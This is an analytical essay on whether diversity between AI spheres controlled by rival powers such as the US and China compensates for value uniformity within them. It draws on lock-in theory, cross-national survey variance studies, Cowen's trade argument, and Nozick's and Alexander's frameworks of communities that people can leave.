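# Whether diversity between AI spheres compensates for uniformity within them

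## What AI spheres are and what "compensates" could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Nobody knows who would control it, but two or three powers might, each using it to shape the values and institutions of the people under its rule. Some writers take comfort in there being more than one power, because even if each made its own territory uniform, the territories would still differ and humanity would keep several ways of living. Others answer that this would make three value systems permanent instead of one, and wouldn't help a person born in the wrong territory. The dispute is over whether diversity between the territories can make up for the lack of it inside them.

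### AI spheres

An AI sphere is the territory and population for which one power or bloc sets the main AI systems and the rules built into them. Imagine a bloc of countries where a single family of models tutors a girl in history. When her father contests his dismissal from work, the court uses the same models to sift the evidence and draft the ruling. The models also rank the news the family reads and tell the police which street gatherings to watch. One office writes the rules for all of this, including what counts as a balanced account of a war or a dangerous opinion. In many countries today, a teacher, a judge, an editor and a police chief can disagree about these things, and someone turned away by one may get help from another. In the imagined bloc, the office can edit one document and overnight change how the models act in all four areas.

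The definition doesn't require a sphere to be uniform. The same office could require tutors to follow whichever tradition the parents choose, and courts to respect local custom. Within-sphere diversity is how much the people and institutions inside one sphere differ in values and ways of life. Between-sphere diversity is how much one sphere as a whole differs from another. Either can be high while the other is low, and surveys can roughly measure both.

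At the end of 2026 the United States and China were both some way from the imagined bloc, though China was closer. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points out that Chinese regulations already require frontier systems to "uphold core socialist values". He finds American efforts looser, because companies write their own principles and Washington mostly waits for the courts. He wants to push Washington to act and may overstate the contrast, since China still had no comprehensive AI law in December, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,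 said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. A Taiwanese report, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, but in December Free Press Journal still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

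Most people live in neither country, and it is an open question which sphere, if any, they would fall into. Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Drexel describes Chinese "smart cities", with surveillance built in, spreading across the Global South. Washington's November chip rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. Buying foreign AI does not by itself put a country inside a foreign sphere, because a government that downloads an open model can retrain it to its own rules. It has much less say over what a policing system does if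 it rents the system finished and receives updates from abroad.

### Value lock-in

A sphere that is uniform today might be plural again in fifty years, or it might never be. The term "lock-in" is meant to distinguish these cases. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines global value lock-in as a change after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set. The condition must last for at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is. "Very unlikely" is meant to reflect more than one person's hunch, and refers roughly to the forecast of an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like this one.

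Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) was instead based on whether key features of a civilisation had become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that test because it depends on whose options one considers. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to AGI, gives another reason to avoid it. If a ruling group could change its mind but never will, that is a central case of lock-in, even though nothing prevents the change. The essay prefers the 2023 definition to any other but acknowledges that it sets no clear threshold. Nobody has said how large a fall in uncertainty counts as significant.

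The word "set" in the definition matters here because it allows lock-in to involve more than one value system. If three powers each froze their own values for ever, the world would have gone from many possible value systems to three, which meets the definition of global value lock-in just as a world under one frozen power does. None of the three would need to conquer the others. Forethought argues that a single country could use AGI to fix its own constitution, and that the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. This would be easier under defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Diversity between spheres is therefore compatible with lock-in, and anyone who offers it as a safeguard has to show that the spheres themselves would remain open to change.

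Lock-in concerns the chances of later change, so a society can be uniform now without being locked in. Many regimes have imposed uniformity but did not last. Finnveden and colleagues note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. A society could also look diverse while being locked in, for example if its constitution protected twelve religions and permanently banned a thirteenth, and loyal AI systems enforced it.

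Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition lumps together a society that rashly froze its best guess and a thoughtful one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. They also think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Judging a sphere therefore requires knowing both whether its values will probably persist and whether people inside it are still free to argue against them.

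### Exit and voice

Someone who dislikes the society she lives in has two remedies, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Exit is leaving for another society, which works only if she knows of the alternatives, can afford to go, and finds a society that will admit her. Voice is trying to change her own society through protest, argument or voting. A sphere can block either remedy by force. It can also do so less visibly. For example, the tutor that teaches her about the world can leave out the places she might prefer, so that no one has to stop her at the border.

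Forethought describes a more extreme possibility, in which rulers could design the preferences of AI systems and eventually of human children. The population would then sincerely endorse its rulers, who would need no surveillance to keep it loyal. Even if the border were open and the ballot secret, nobody would use either to object. Counting emigrants or protesters would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the remedies were real.

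### Four worlds to compare

Whether diversity between spheres compensates for uniformity within them depends largely on what we compare that arrangement with. There are four worlds to consider.

| | Uniform inside | Diverse inside |
|---|---|---|
| **One order for the whole world** | one uniform world | one diverse world |
| **Several spheres** | uniform spheres | diverse spheres |

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has twelve ways of life worth keeping. One uniform world would keep one of them, and three uniform spheres would keep at most three. Diverse spheres, or one diverse world, might keep all twelve. On this crude count, uniform spheres are better than global uniformity, but they save at most two of the eleven ways of life that global uniformity would destroy, or just under a fifth.

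Write W for how good a world is, by whatever standard one favours. The claim that uniform spheres are an improvement on global uniformity is then

W(uniform spheres) > W(one uniform world),

while the claim that they compensate is

W(uniform spheres) ≥ W(diverse spheres), or W(uniform spheres) ≥ W(one diverse world).

Diversity between spheres compensates for uniformity within them only if it fully offsets the loss. A worker who recovers a fifth of her lost wages is better off than if she had recovered nothing, but we wouldn't say she had been compensated. One version of the claim compares uniform spheres with diverse spheres, which holds the number of powers fixed and so isolates the loss from uniformity. The other compares uniform spheres with one diverse world, which tests whether borders between blocs can provide the benefits that differences among neighbours otherwise would.

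The compensation claim could still be true, because the value of ways of life depends on more than their number. The nine that disappear might be near-duplicates of the three that remain, or worse than them. Uniformity might also bring some benefit, such as civil peace. But a defender of the claim has to argue for one of these possibilities. Showing that global uniformity would be terrible supports only the weaker claim.

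Arguments for a world with several centres of AI power often stop at the weaker claim. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that argues for taking decentralised futures more seriously, lists the dangers of leaving AGI to one organisation, including value lock-in, stagnation, corruption and single points of failure. But the post mostly favours a broad network of people, institutions and AI agents under shared norms, and it places a handful of governments with nationalised AI projects somewhere between that network and a single global authority. Its case therefore applies only partly to uniform spheres, because a citizen of one would still face most of the listed dangers within it. The post also grants that having several powers may bring instability, coordination failures and the spread of dangerous technology, so even the weaker claim needs some defence.

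A defender of spheres might reply that the diverse worlds are not available. If the only choice is between one uniform world and several uniform spheres, the weaker claim is enough to decide it. This is a fair point about the decision, provided there is evidence that diversity within the spheres is unachievable, but it does not reduce the loss caused by uniformity within them.

### Three standards

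So far W has stood for "how good a world is", but "good" has not been defined. People who argue about spheres have at least three different standards in mind, and whether diversity between spheres compensates for uniformity within them can depend on the standard.

*Moral learning* concerns whether the arrangement makes humanity as a whole more likely to notice and correct its moral mistakes. A second sphere helps only if it tries something different and someone elsewhere sees the result and can act on it. The number of spheres limits the number of experiments, at least when each sphere is uniform. More variety may not emerge over time, either. Forethought raises the possibility that moral progress depends on new generations replacing older ones, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. If so, a power that could design its successors might lose the means of correcting itself.

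*Justice to individuals* requires that the arrangement give each person what she is owed. Exit and voice matter mainly to this standard. A freer sphere elsewhere is worth little to someone who cannot reach it. A strict utilitarian, who adds up gains and losses across everyone, would deny that this is a separate standard. On most other moral views it is separate, because a benefit to strangers does not make up for a wrong done to her.

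*Insurance* concerns the risk that one shared mistake ruins everything. If each power has a 10 per cent chance of building a ruinous moral error into its systems, a world ruled by one power has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong as a whole. With two powers whose errors are independent, the chance that both go wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But their errors may have common causes, such as similar training data or the same mistaken theory. If a common cause accounts for half of each power's risk, the chance that both go wrong is about 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

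The chance that at least one power fails rises instead, from 10 per cent with one power to 19 per cent with two independent ones. For an error that stays within one power's sphere, such as an unjust family law, this increase may be worth accepting to avoid total loss. For an error that spreads, such as an engineered pathogen, 19 per cent is the relevant risk, so the second power makes things worse.

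Contact between the powers could strengthen or weaken insurance. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests would help each side catch its own errors, but if both relied on the same tests, they would share those tests' gaps. The incident channel carries less of this risk because it would share warnings rather than methods. But its value depends on details the governments had not made public by mid-November, including who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

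An arrangement can do well by one of these standards and badly by another because they measure different things: what humanity eventually knows, what happens to each person, and how far failures coincide. Suppose one of two uniform spheres bans a religion. After sixty years its rulers see that tolerance has not harmed the other sphere, and they lift the ban. Humanity has learned something, but a believer who died in the thirtieth year, after the other sphere had refused her a visa, did not benefit. If the border were sealed so that neither sphere heard anything of the other, errors would no longer spread between them, which is good for insurance, but the rulers would never see the comparison and the ban would stay. A single diverse world might leave every person free to live as she chose and still be exposed to shared failure, because its hospitals and power stations depended on one family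 of AI models with an undiscovered flaw.

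## Survey evidence: how much disagreement lies within countries and how much between them

How much diversity a uniform sphere would destroy depends on how much the people inside it disagree now. The loss would be small if people within each country already shared nearly the same values and the countries differed sharply, but large if most of the world's disagreement is between people in the same country. In the second case, the remaining differences between spheres would have to be very large to compensate. Researchers can use opinion surveys to find out which case is closer to the truth, but they first need a way to divide total diversity into a part within societies and a part between them.

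### Counting value systems

Ecologists met the same problem with species. Robert Whittaker proposed in 1960 that the diversity of a landscape equals the diversity of a typical site multiplied by the variation between sites. In 2007 Lou Jost worked out how to measure diversity so that neither factor depends on the other. Applied to values, the rule is

total diversity = within-sphere diversity × between-sphere diversity.

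The first factor is the number of value systems in a typical sphere. The second is 1 if the spheres are identical and rises to the number of spheres if they have nothing in common. Two spheres of equal size that each hold the same eight equally common value systems score 8 × 1 = 8. If each becomes uniform, and they settle on different systems, they score 1 × 2 = 2. Total diversity falls by three-quarters, even though between-sphere diversity doubles to the maximum for two spheres. Uniform spheres can never hold more value systems in total than there are spheres. Spheres that are internally diverse and also differ from each other score higher than both of these cases. If each held eight systems and they shared only four, the score would be 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3.

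Some value systems are more common than others, so Jost's method gives less weight to rare ones. It computes exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of people who hold each system. The result is the number of equally common systems that would be just as diverse. If 90 per cent of people hold one system and 10 per cent another, the result is about 1.4, not 2. Differences in the size of spheres lower the count in the same way. Three uniform spheres with 70, 20 and 10 per cent of humanity would count as about 2.2 value systems.

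This method treats any two value systems as either the same or wholly different, so it counts as much diversity between two closely related Protestant churches as between Protestantism and Maoism. To distinguish these cases, we need a measure that includes how far apart the value systems are.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is that children obey their parents. The variance of the answers is their average squared distance from the overall mean, and it splits exactly into two parts:

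total variance = average variance inside countries + variance of the country averages.

If every country became uniform at its present average, only the share of variance that lies between countries, b, would remain. To restore the original total, the variance of the averages would have to grow by a factor of 1/b. Because variance grows with the square of distance, the averages would have to be 1/√b times as far apart as they are now, or about 2.6 times for b = 0.15.

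For example, if two countries of equal size have averages of 4 and 6 and b is 0.15, the typical spread within each country (the standard deviation) is about 2.4 points, which is more than the 2-point gap between their averages. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the country with the lower average would give a higher answer than a random person from the other country about 28 per cent of the time. If both countries became uniform, everyone would answer 4 or 6, and the averages would have to move to about 2.4 and 7.6 to restore the original variance.

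This test favors the compensation claim. The variance would return to its old level, but only two answers would remain in the world, and the many people in both countries who would have chosen 5 would find no society near their view.

The requirement is harder to meet for spheres than for countries. A sphere would contain many countries, and if it became uniform it would lose the differences among them as well as those among each country's citizens. The share of variance between spheres therefore can't exceed the share between countries. If countries account for 16 per cent of the variance, and half of that lies between countries in the same sphere, spheres account for 8 per cent and would have to be about 3.5 times as far apart as they are now.

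### What the surveys find

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled data from 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing work-related values across countries. The data covered 32 countries and regions. The framework scores how readily people accept unequal power, how far they put themselves before their group, how much they value competition over care, and how nervous uncertain situations make them. On these four scales, about 16 to 21 per cent of the variance lay between countries. With these measured values of b in place of the illustrative one, internally uniform countries would have to move 2.2 to 2.5 times as far apart to keep the total variance the same.

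Each data point in that analysis was the average of a sample, such as a class of students. Averaging hides the disagreement within each sample, so country probably explains a smaller share of the variance among individuals. Hofstede found that country accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variance in answers to his survey. On the other hand, the 558 studies used different methods, which may account for some of the variance they found within countries.

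Taras and colleagues also sorted the samples into only seven occupational groups, from workers to top managers, and about half the variance in acceptance of unequal power lay between those groups. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. If so, and if an American and a Chinese sphere each became uniform, both would lose the difference between lawyers and construction workers, and making the spheres less alike wouldn't restore it.

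Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?”*, avoided the problem of sample averages by using individual answers from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to representative samples around the world. Their main analysis covered 243 questions and 87,882 people in 59 countries. They had independent judges sort the questions by subject, then averaged the between-country share for each subject. The last column below applies 1/√b to their averages.

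| Subject of the questions | Variance between countries | Times as far apart countries would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 3.3 |
| Economy | 13% | 2.8 |
| Migration | 17% | 2.4 |
| Corruption | 17% | 2.4 |
| Religion | 26% | 2.0 |
| Sexuality | 31% | 1.8 |

Differences between countries matter much more for some subjects than for others, which a single value of b doesn't show. But countries did not account for more than half the variance on any question Palikot and colleagues examined.

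Defenders of spheres can reasonably object that survey answers are noisy. People misread questions or answer carelessly, and the calculation counts the resulting scatter as disagreement within countries, so the true value of b, the share of variance between countries, must be somewhat higher than the measured one. If b is measured at 0.15 and two-fifths of the variance within countries is noise, the corrected share is 0.15/0.66, or about 23 per cent. For differences between countries to account for half of the real disagreement, noise would have to make up more than four-fifths of the variance within them. That much noise seems unlikely in a professional survey, so correcting for it narrows the gap but probably still leaves most of the disagreement within countries.

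A second qualification is that the percentages don't show how much people disagree in total. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used data from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Value Survey samples from 62 countries, with about 169,000 people in all. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence. A uniform sphere built around those shared priorities would override fewer people than the percentages alone suggest, though people who rank autonomy equally highly can still disagree about divorce. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that are shared within a society but differ between societies. Fischer and Schwartz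 ruled out people's habits in using rating scales, and their tendency to judge themselves against their compatriots, as explanations for the results.

### Why countries can still look very different

Some researchers reach the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who created a well-known cultural map of the world, argued in 2010 that differences between nations are much larger than differences within them. The disagreement is partly over whether to analyze survey questions one at a time or together.

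Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) compared answers to many World Values Survey questions at once, using the fixation index from genetics. In genetics, the index measures how far gene frequencies in two groups differ from what random mating across the whole population would produce. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that the baseline for the cultural version is a population in which everyone learns from everyone else. The index is the variance between two groups divided by the total variance, so it equals b for a world that contains only those two groups. Muthukrishna and colleagues used it to build two scales, one of distance from the United States and one of distance from China. A preprint of the paper, *Beyond WEIRD Psychology* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), also reports that the United States is relatively homogeneous.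 That result comes from comparing regions, and two regions can have the same average even when people within each disagree strongly.

Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, tested how accurately a person's survey answers predict their country. They took equal numbers of respondents from two countries at a time and trained a statistical model on three-quarters of them, using up to 189 questions. They then used the model to predict the country of each remaining respondent. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model's accuracy averaged 95.5 per cent for pairs that included the United States and 97.8 per cent for pairs that included China.

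This is consistent with the finding that most variance lies inside countries. In the earlier example of two countries with b = 0.15, the best guess about a person's country from one question is right about 66 per cent of the time. With sixteen such questions, whose answers are unrelated to one another inside each country, the best guess is right about 95 per cent of the time. Real answers are related, so reaching that accuracy would take more questions. On each of the sixteen questions, 85 per cent of the variance still lies inside the countries, and uniformity within them would still remove it. Accurate guessing shows that distinct national cultures exist, which a defender of spheres needs to establish, but it doesn't show that people within those cultures agree.

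The rankings also give some idea of which populations might share a sphere. In the analysis by Liew and colleagues, Hong Kong and Taiwan were among the places closest to China, but so were Spain and Sweden. Malaysia was among the most distant. Singapore and Peru were among the closest to the United States. A sphere that formed around trade or geography could therefore contain populations with very different values, and making it uniform would remove more diversity than the variance inside its leading country suggests.

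### Whether countries are moving apart

Spheres could still compensate in the future if their values were diverging fast enough. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 respondents in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured the spread of the averages. The spread increased over time on 27 of the 40 questions.

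The spread grew most, by 141 per cent, on whether homosexuality is justifiable. It grew by 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. In the first surveys, for example, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child, while in the latest, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Most of the divergence came from high-income Western countries adopting more tolerant and individualist values while values in much of the world stayed the same.

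Growth of 141 per cent left countries 2.4 times as far apart on homosexuality, which is more than the required factor of 1.8 in the table for questions about sexuality. Another four decades of the same growth would more than replace the variance that uniformity removed on that subject. But homosexuality was the extreme case, and 13 of the 40 questions showed no divergence. Growth of 42 per cent would fall short for every subject in the table. A scale with fixed ends also leaves less room for a second such increase, and the pace has slowed. In a fixed group of 33 countries, Jackson and Medvedev found more distinctive values in the 2000s than in the 1990s but no significant change from the 2000s to the 2010s.

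Countries in the same region have meanwhile become more alike. If spheres followed regions, the share of variance between spheres could rise even while differences inside them shrank. This trend is the most favourable to the compensation claim. However, Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement inside countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. So far, the growing distance between countries has mostly come on top of disagreement inside them rather than replacing it.

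In the survey data, countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway have reached a consensus on tolerance of divorce and abortion, and China and Ghana on different values. The association is weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.07) and may be partly arithmetic, because a country with an average near one end of a scale has little room for disagreement. It is therefore weak evidence that uniformity within countries makes them more distinctive, which would partly compensate for the diversity lost within them.

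### Laws and institutions

A more serious objection is that attitude surveys measure the wrong thing. Suppose 45 per cent of people in one country and 55 per cent in another favour allowing divorce, and each country's law follows the majority. Only 1 per cent of the variance in opinion lies between the countries, but all of the variance in law does, and the law matters much more to a woman who wants to leave her husband.

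Some evidence suggests that surveys of values miss the largest differences between countries. Saucier and colleagues (2014) compared answers from more than 8,000 people, most of them students, in 30 countries. Countries differed most in religion, everyday behaviour governed by norms, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnic nationalism. They differed less in the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of values Hofstede studied, and acknowledge that grouping people by country may work best for language and customs.

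The objection is right that a b of 15 per cent is not the share of all human diversity that borders protect. Borders protect a much larger share of the diversity in institutions. This strengthens the case that several uniform spheres are better than one uniform world, since two or three legal orders would survive instead of one.

It gives less support to the claim that diversity between spheres compensates for uniformity within them, because three uniform spheres would still keep at most three kinds of family law. Citizens can also disagree with their country's law, at least where they have freedom of speech, and the surveys record that disagreement. The 45 per cent in the second country who oppose divorce can live by their own view and try to win the next vote. A sphere that was uniform in values as well as in law would have no such minority. The rules built into AI systems are closer to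 law than to opinion, so surveys can't show how much those rules differ between powers.

### What trade does to each kind of diversity

The calculations so far measure how much diversity the world contains, but not who can make use of it. The economist Tyler Cowen took up that second question in *Creative Destruction* (2002), where he argued that trade raises cultural diversity within societies and lowers it across them.

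If two towns each have one style of music, their total diversity is 1 × 2 = 2. Once they trade recordings and people in both towns listen to both styles, the total is still 2 × 1 = 2. A traveller visiting both will complain that they have become the same, but each resident can now choose between two styles instead of having only one. Cowen thinks that critics of globalisation too often take the traveller's side. He thinks diversity serves individuals when they can choose from it where they live, and that a difference between two distant places does little for someone who has access to only one of them.

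Uniform spheres would reverse this process. If two spheres both contained the same two ways of life, and each then kept only a different one, diversity would go from 2 × 1 to 1 × 2. The total would stay the same, but every resident would lose half her options. A sphere system could therefore pass the test of restoring total diversity and still leave each person worse off.

Cowen accepts that trade also destroys some local traditions, so total diversity can fall as well as change its form. His examples, mostly cultural goods such as music, film and textiles, may be a poor guide to values and laws. A person can play a foreign record without her neighbours' consent, but she can't divorce under a foreign law unless a court agrees to apply it. Surveys also give little reason to extend his prediction to values. Jackson and Medvedev found that during four decades of expanding trade, national values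 moved apart on most questions, while disagreement within countries did not generally rise.

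## Philosophical argument: Nozick's meta-utopia and Scott Alexander's Archipelago

Cowen thinks diversity helps people only when they can reach it, and one way to reach it is to move. A community could then be as uniform as its members liked, provided that anyone who disliked it could leave for a different one. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for such a world in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Forty years later the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a more detailed version, the Archipelago. A defender of uniform AI spheres might borrow these arguments, since both men accept uniformity inside communities and look for variety between them. But both arguments assume that there are many communities and that people can move easily between them.

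### Worlds that anyone can leave

Nozick asks the reader to imagine being able to create a world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. Every inhabitant has the same power. Anyone who would prefer a different world can imagine it and move there without difficulty or loss, and the first world continues without them. People keep creating worlds and leaving them. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and believe would last. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants are free to leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some are not.

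In this model, free exit protects people without any bill of rights. Suppose the creator of a world makes himself its absolute monarch and lives off everyone else's work. The others can all move to a copy of the world that lacks only him. More generally, an association is stable only if no smaller group within it could make each of its members better off by seceding. This condition is closely related to the core in game theory, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on by breaking away.

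Similar reasoning settles who gets in. An association admits a newcomer only if

U(with her) ≥ U(without her),

where U is how well off its existing members are. If one association offers her less than her presence is worth to it, another that values her equally can offer slightly more. She can imagine any number of bidders, so the offers rise until she receives her full marginal contribution, which is whatever her presence adds. Nozick compares this to firms competing for a worker. He presents the argument as intuitive rather than formal, and he concedes that stable worlds might not exist. If a community of n people produced total benefits of n² and shared them equally, each member would get n, and people would keep leaving for larger communities.

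A creator could cheat by imagining slaves who want nothing more than to serve him, so Nozick rules out any world whose creator knows that its inhabitants will prefer it because of how he described them. Rulers who designed the preferences of children, as in Forethought's scenario, would be breaking this rule. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, finds the real-world version of the argument much less protective because it judges a community only by whether its present members want to be there. Rulers could meet that standard by brainwashing or even killing everyone who was dissatisfied, so a perfectly indoctrinated sphere would count as a utopia. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016) considers adding a requirement that preferences be authentic but notes that philosophers don't agree on what makes them so.

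### From imagined worlds to real communities

In the real world, people can't create their ideal neighbours, and moving is expensive. Nozick argues that we should still get as close to the model as we can, because people differ too much for one society to suit them all. He asks readers to describe the society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Emma Goldman and Henry Ford, and to say whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. Even people who share values weigh them differently. He concludes that utopia should be a "meta-utopia", a framework in which people found, join and leave communities that pursue different ideals. He equates the framework with the minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts.

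The communities don't have to be liberal. One could ban books or regulate sex, and a commune could require members to share all their income or leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that Nozick seems to expect each community to be homogeneous, with all the variety between communities, and describes this as puzzling and unnecessary to his argument. This expectation is the part of his view that most resembles the case for uniform spheres.

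However, Nozick does not extend the same permission to nations, which he thinks should let citizens opt out of their requirements. In a commune of two hundred people, members have to live beside anyone who refuses to share, and they may jointly own the land. Citizens of a nation may dislike knowing that dissenters exist, but they needn't meet them. Nozick admits he can't settle cases in between, such as a village majority that wants to ban offensive behaviour in the street. An AI sphere of several hundred million people is clearly on the scale of a nation, so its rulers couldn't appeal to Nozick to justify making it uniform.

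Free choice would probably not make it uniform either. In a 1978 essay, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick took the kibbutz as a fair test of how many people would choose socialism if they had a decent alternative. About 6 per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live on one. He suspected that socialists are tempted to impose their ideal on everyone because they sense that too few people would volunteer. This is weak evidence, since it covers one country and one type of community, but it fits the survey finding that most disagreement is within countries.

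The framework is also hard to use in defence of spheres because, as Bader explains, diversity is not its goal. A variety of communities matters only because people want different things, and if everyone wanted the same thing, one kind of community would be better. If three powers imposed three very different ideologies that few of their residents would have picked, diversity between spheres would be high, but on this argument it would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't bring anyone closer to the life they want.

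### Design devices and filter devices

Nozick has a separate argument for readers who believe that one kind of society is best for everyone. Somebody would still have to find out which kind, and Nozick distinguishes two methods. With a design device, planners decide what the best society would be and build it. With a filter device, they start from many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. A filter usually takes less knowledge to build, because people can often recognise a bad society without being able to describe the best one.

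In the framework, any group may try a pattern of life, and people filter these patterns by leaving communities or changing them. Some communities empty, while others grow and attract imitators. As the surviving communities improve, new proposals build on better examples and people expect more. People can also return to a pattern they once rejected if conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do.

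An office that writes the rules for a whole sphere's AI systems is a design device. Three such offices would produce three designs, but they would act as a filter only if something eliminated the worse ones. If residents can't leave, rulers could still copy what works in other spheres, but the rulers would decide what counts as working. A ruler who cares most about staying in power might copy the other spheres' policing methods.

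Planners with AGI might answer that they could simulate thousands of societies and filter out the worse ones. Nozick insisted that people must try ideas out, not just simulate them on a computer, partly because some ideas come only from watching how people's lives fit together in practice. Much better simulations would weaken that reply. But the planners would still have to choose a standard for ranking the simulated societies, and people disagree about what it should be.

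### The Archipelago

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014, reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged) begins with a problem for liberalism. Liberal societies let people do as they like unless they harm others, but many harms are indirect. Tobacco advertising, for example, leads more people to smoke. If the state may act against such harms, every faction can claim that its opponents' way of life damages society and try to ban it, but if it may not, people who want a community with stricter norms can't have one.

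Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and strict libertarians each start their own communities, usually with a charter that newcomers must accept. A central government called UniGov has an army to stop the communities from invading one another. It also stops them from polluting in ways that harm others and from broadcasting to communities that don't want to listen. People who benefit from expensive schools on a high-tax island and then move to a low-tax one may have to pay extra tax.

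UniGov's most important work concerns children, who never agreed to a charter. A UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them. If a girl on the Christian island turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can ask at a UniGov embassy for a free flight out. If anyone threatens her or her family for it, UniGov will destroy the town. The capital admits anyone who doesn't want to go anywhere else. An island may shut out foreign television, but it can't stop its children from learning that other islands exist. Nozick had seen the same conflict without resolving it. He wrote that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but that their parents may not want them to hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

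Alexander's story depends heavily on the wizard and the empty islands. He doesn't explain who commands UniGov's army, who writes the school curriculum, or how residents could remove a bad government. Free exit might also split the islands into communities too small to support themselves, since anyone facing punishment could leave and start again. These would be serious faults in a constitution, but they matter less here because Alexander is offering a pure case with which to compare real societies. He doubts that the whole scheme is practical but thinks we should become somewhat more like it where we can.

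In 2008, Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, proposed a version called Patchwork, which has no UniGov. Shareholders would own thousands of small states and run them for profit. Residents would have no vote, so their main protection would be the owners' fear of losing them to a competitor.

### What the arguments assume

Nozick's and Alexander's arguments depend on the same five conditions, which hold in their imagined worlds for different reasons.

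| Condition | Nozick's model | The Archipelago |
|---|---|---|
| Many communities | People can imagine as many as they like | Any self-sufficient group can start one |
| Cheap founding | Imagining a world costs nothing | UniGov supplies a ship |
| Effective exit | Leaving costs nothing | Embassies, free transport, classes for children |
| Open entry | Communities bid for members | The capital takes anyone |
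| A neutral enforcer | The rules of the thought experiment | UniGov and its army |

Two or three uniform AI spheres would fail the first condition by definition, and a simple example shows how much that matters. Suppose that ten yes-or-no questions about how to live each divide humanity evenly, and that a person's answer to one doesn't help predict her answers to the rest. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. A single uniform world would match the average person's answers on five questions. If two spheres gave opposite answers to everything and she could choose between them, the better one would match hers on about 6.2. Adding a third sphere, with the three spread as evenly as possible, would raise this only to about 6.6.

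A few communities could suit people better than these figures suggest, because real opinions come in clusters. Religious people, for example, are more likely to oppose divorce. But the example also assumes that the powers position themselves to offer residents the widest choice, which favors spheres. Even if they did, free movement might not keep the spheres separate. If AI systems improved with more users and tax revenue, a sphere's benefits could grow faster than its population. Nozick's n² problem would then arise, and people would gather in the largest sphere.

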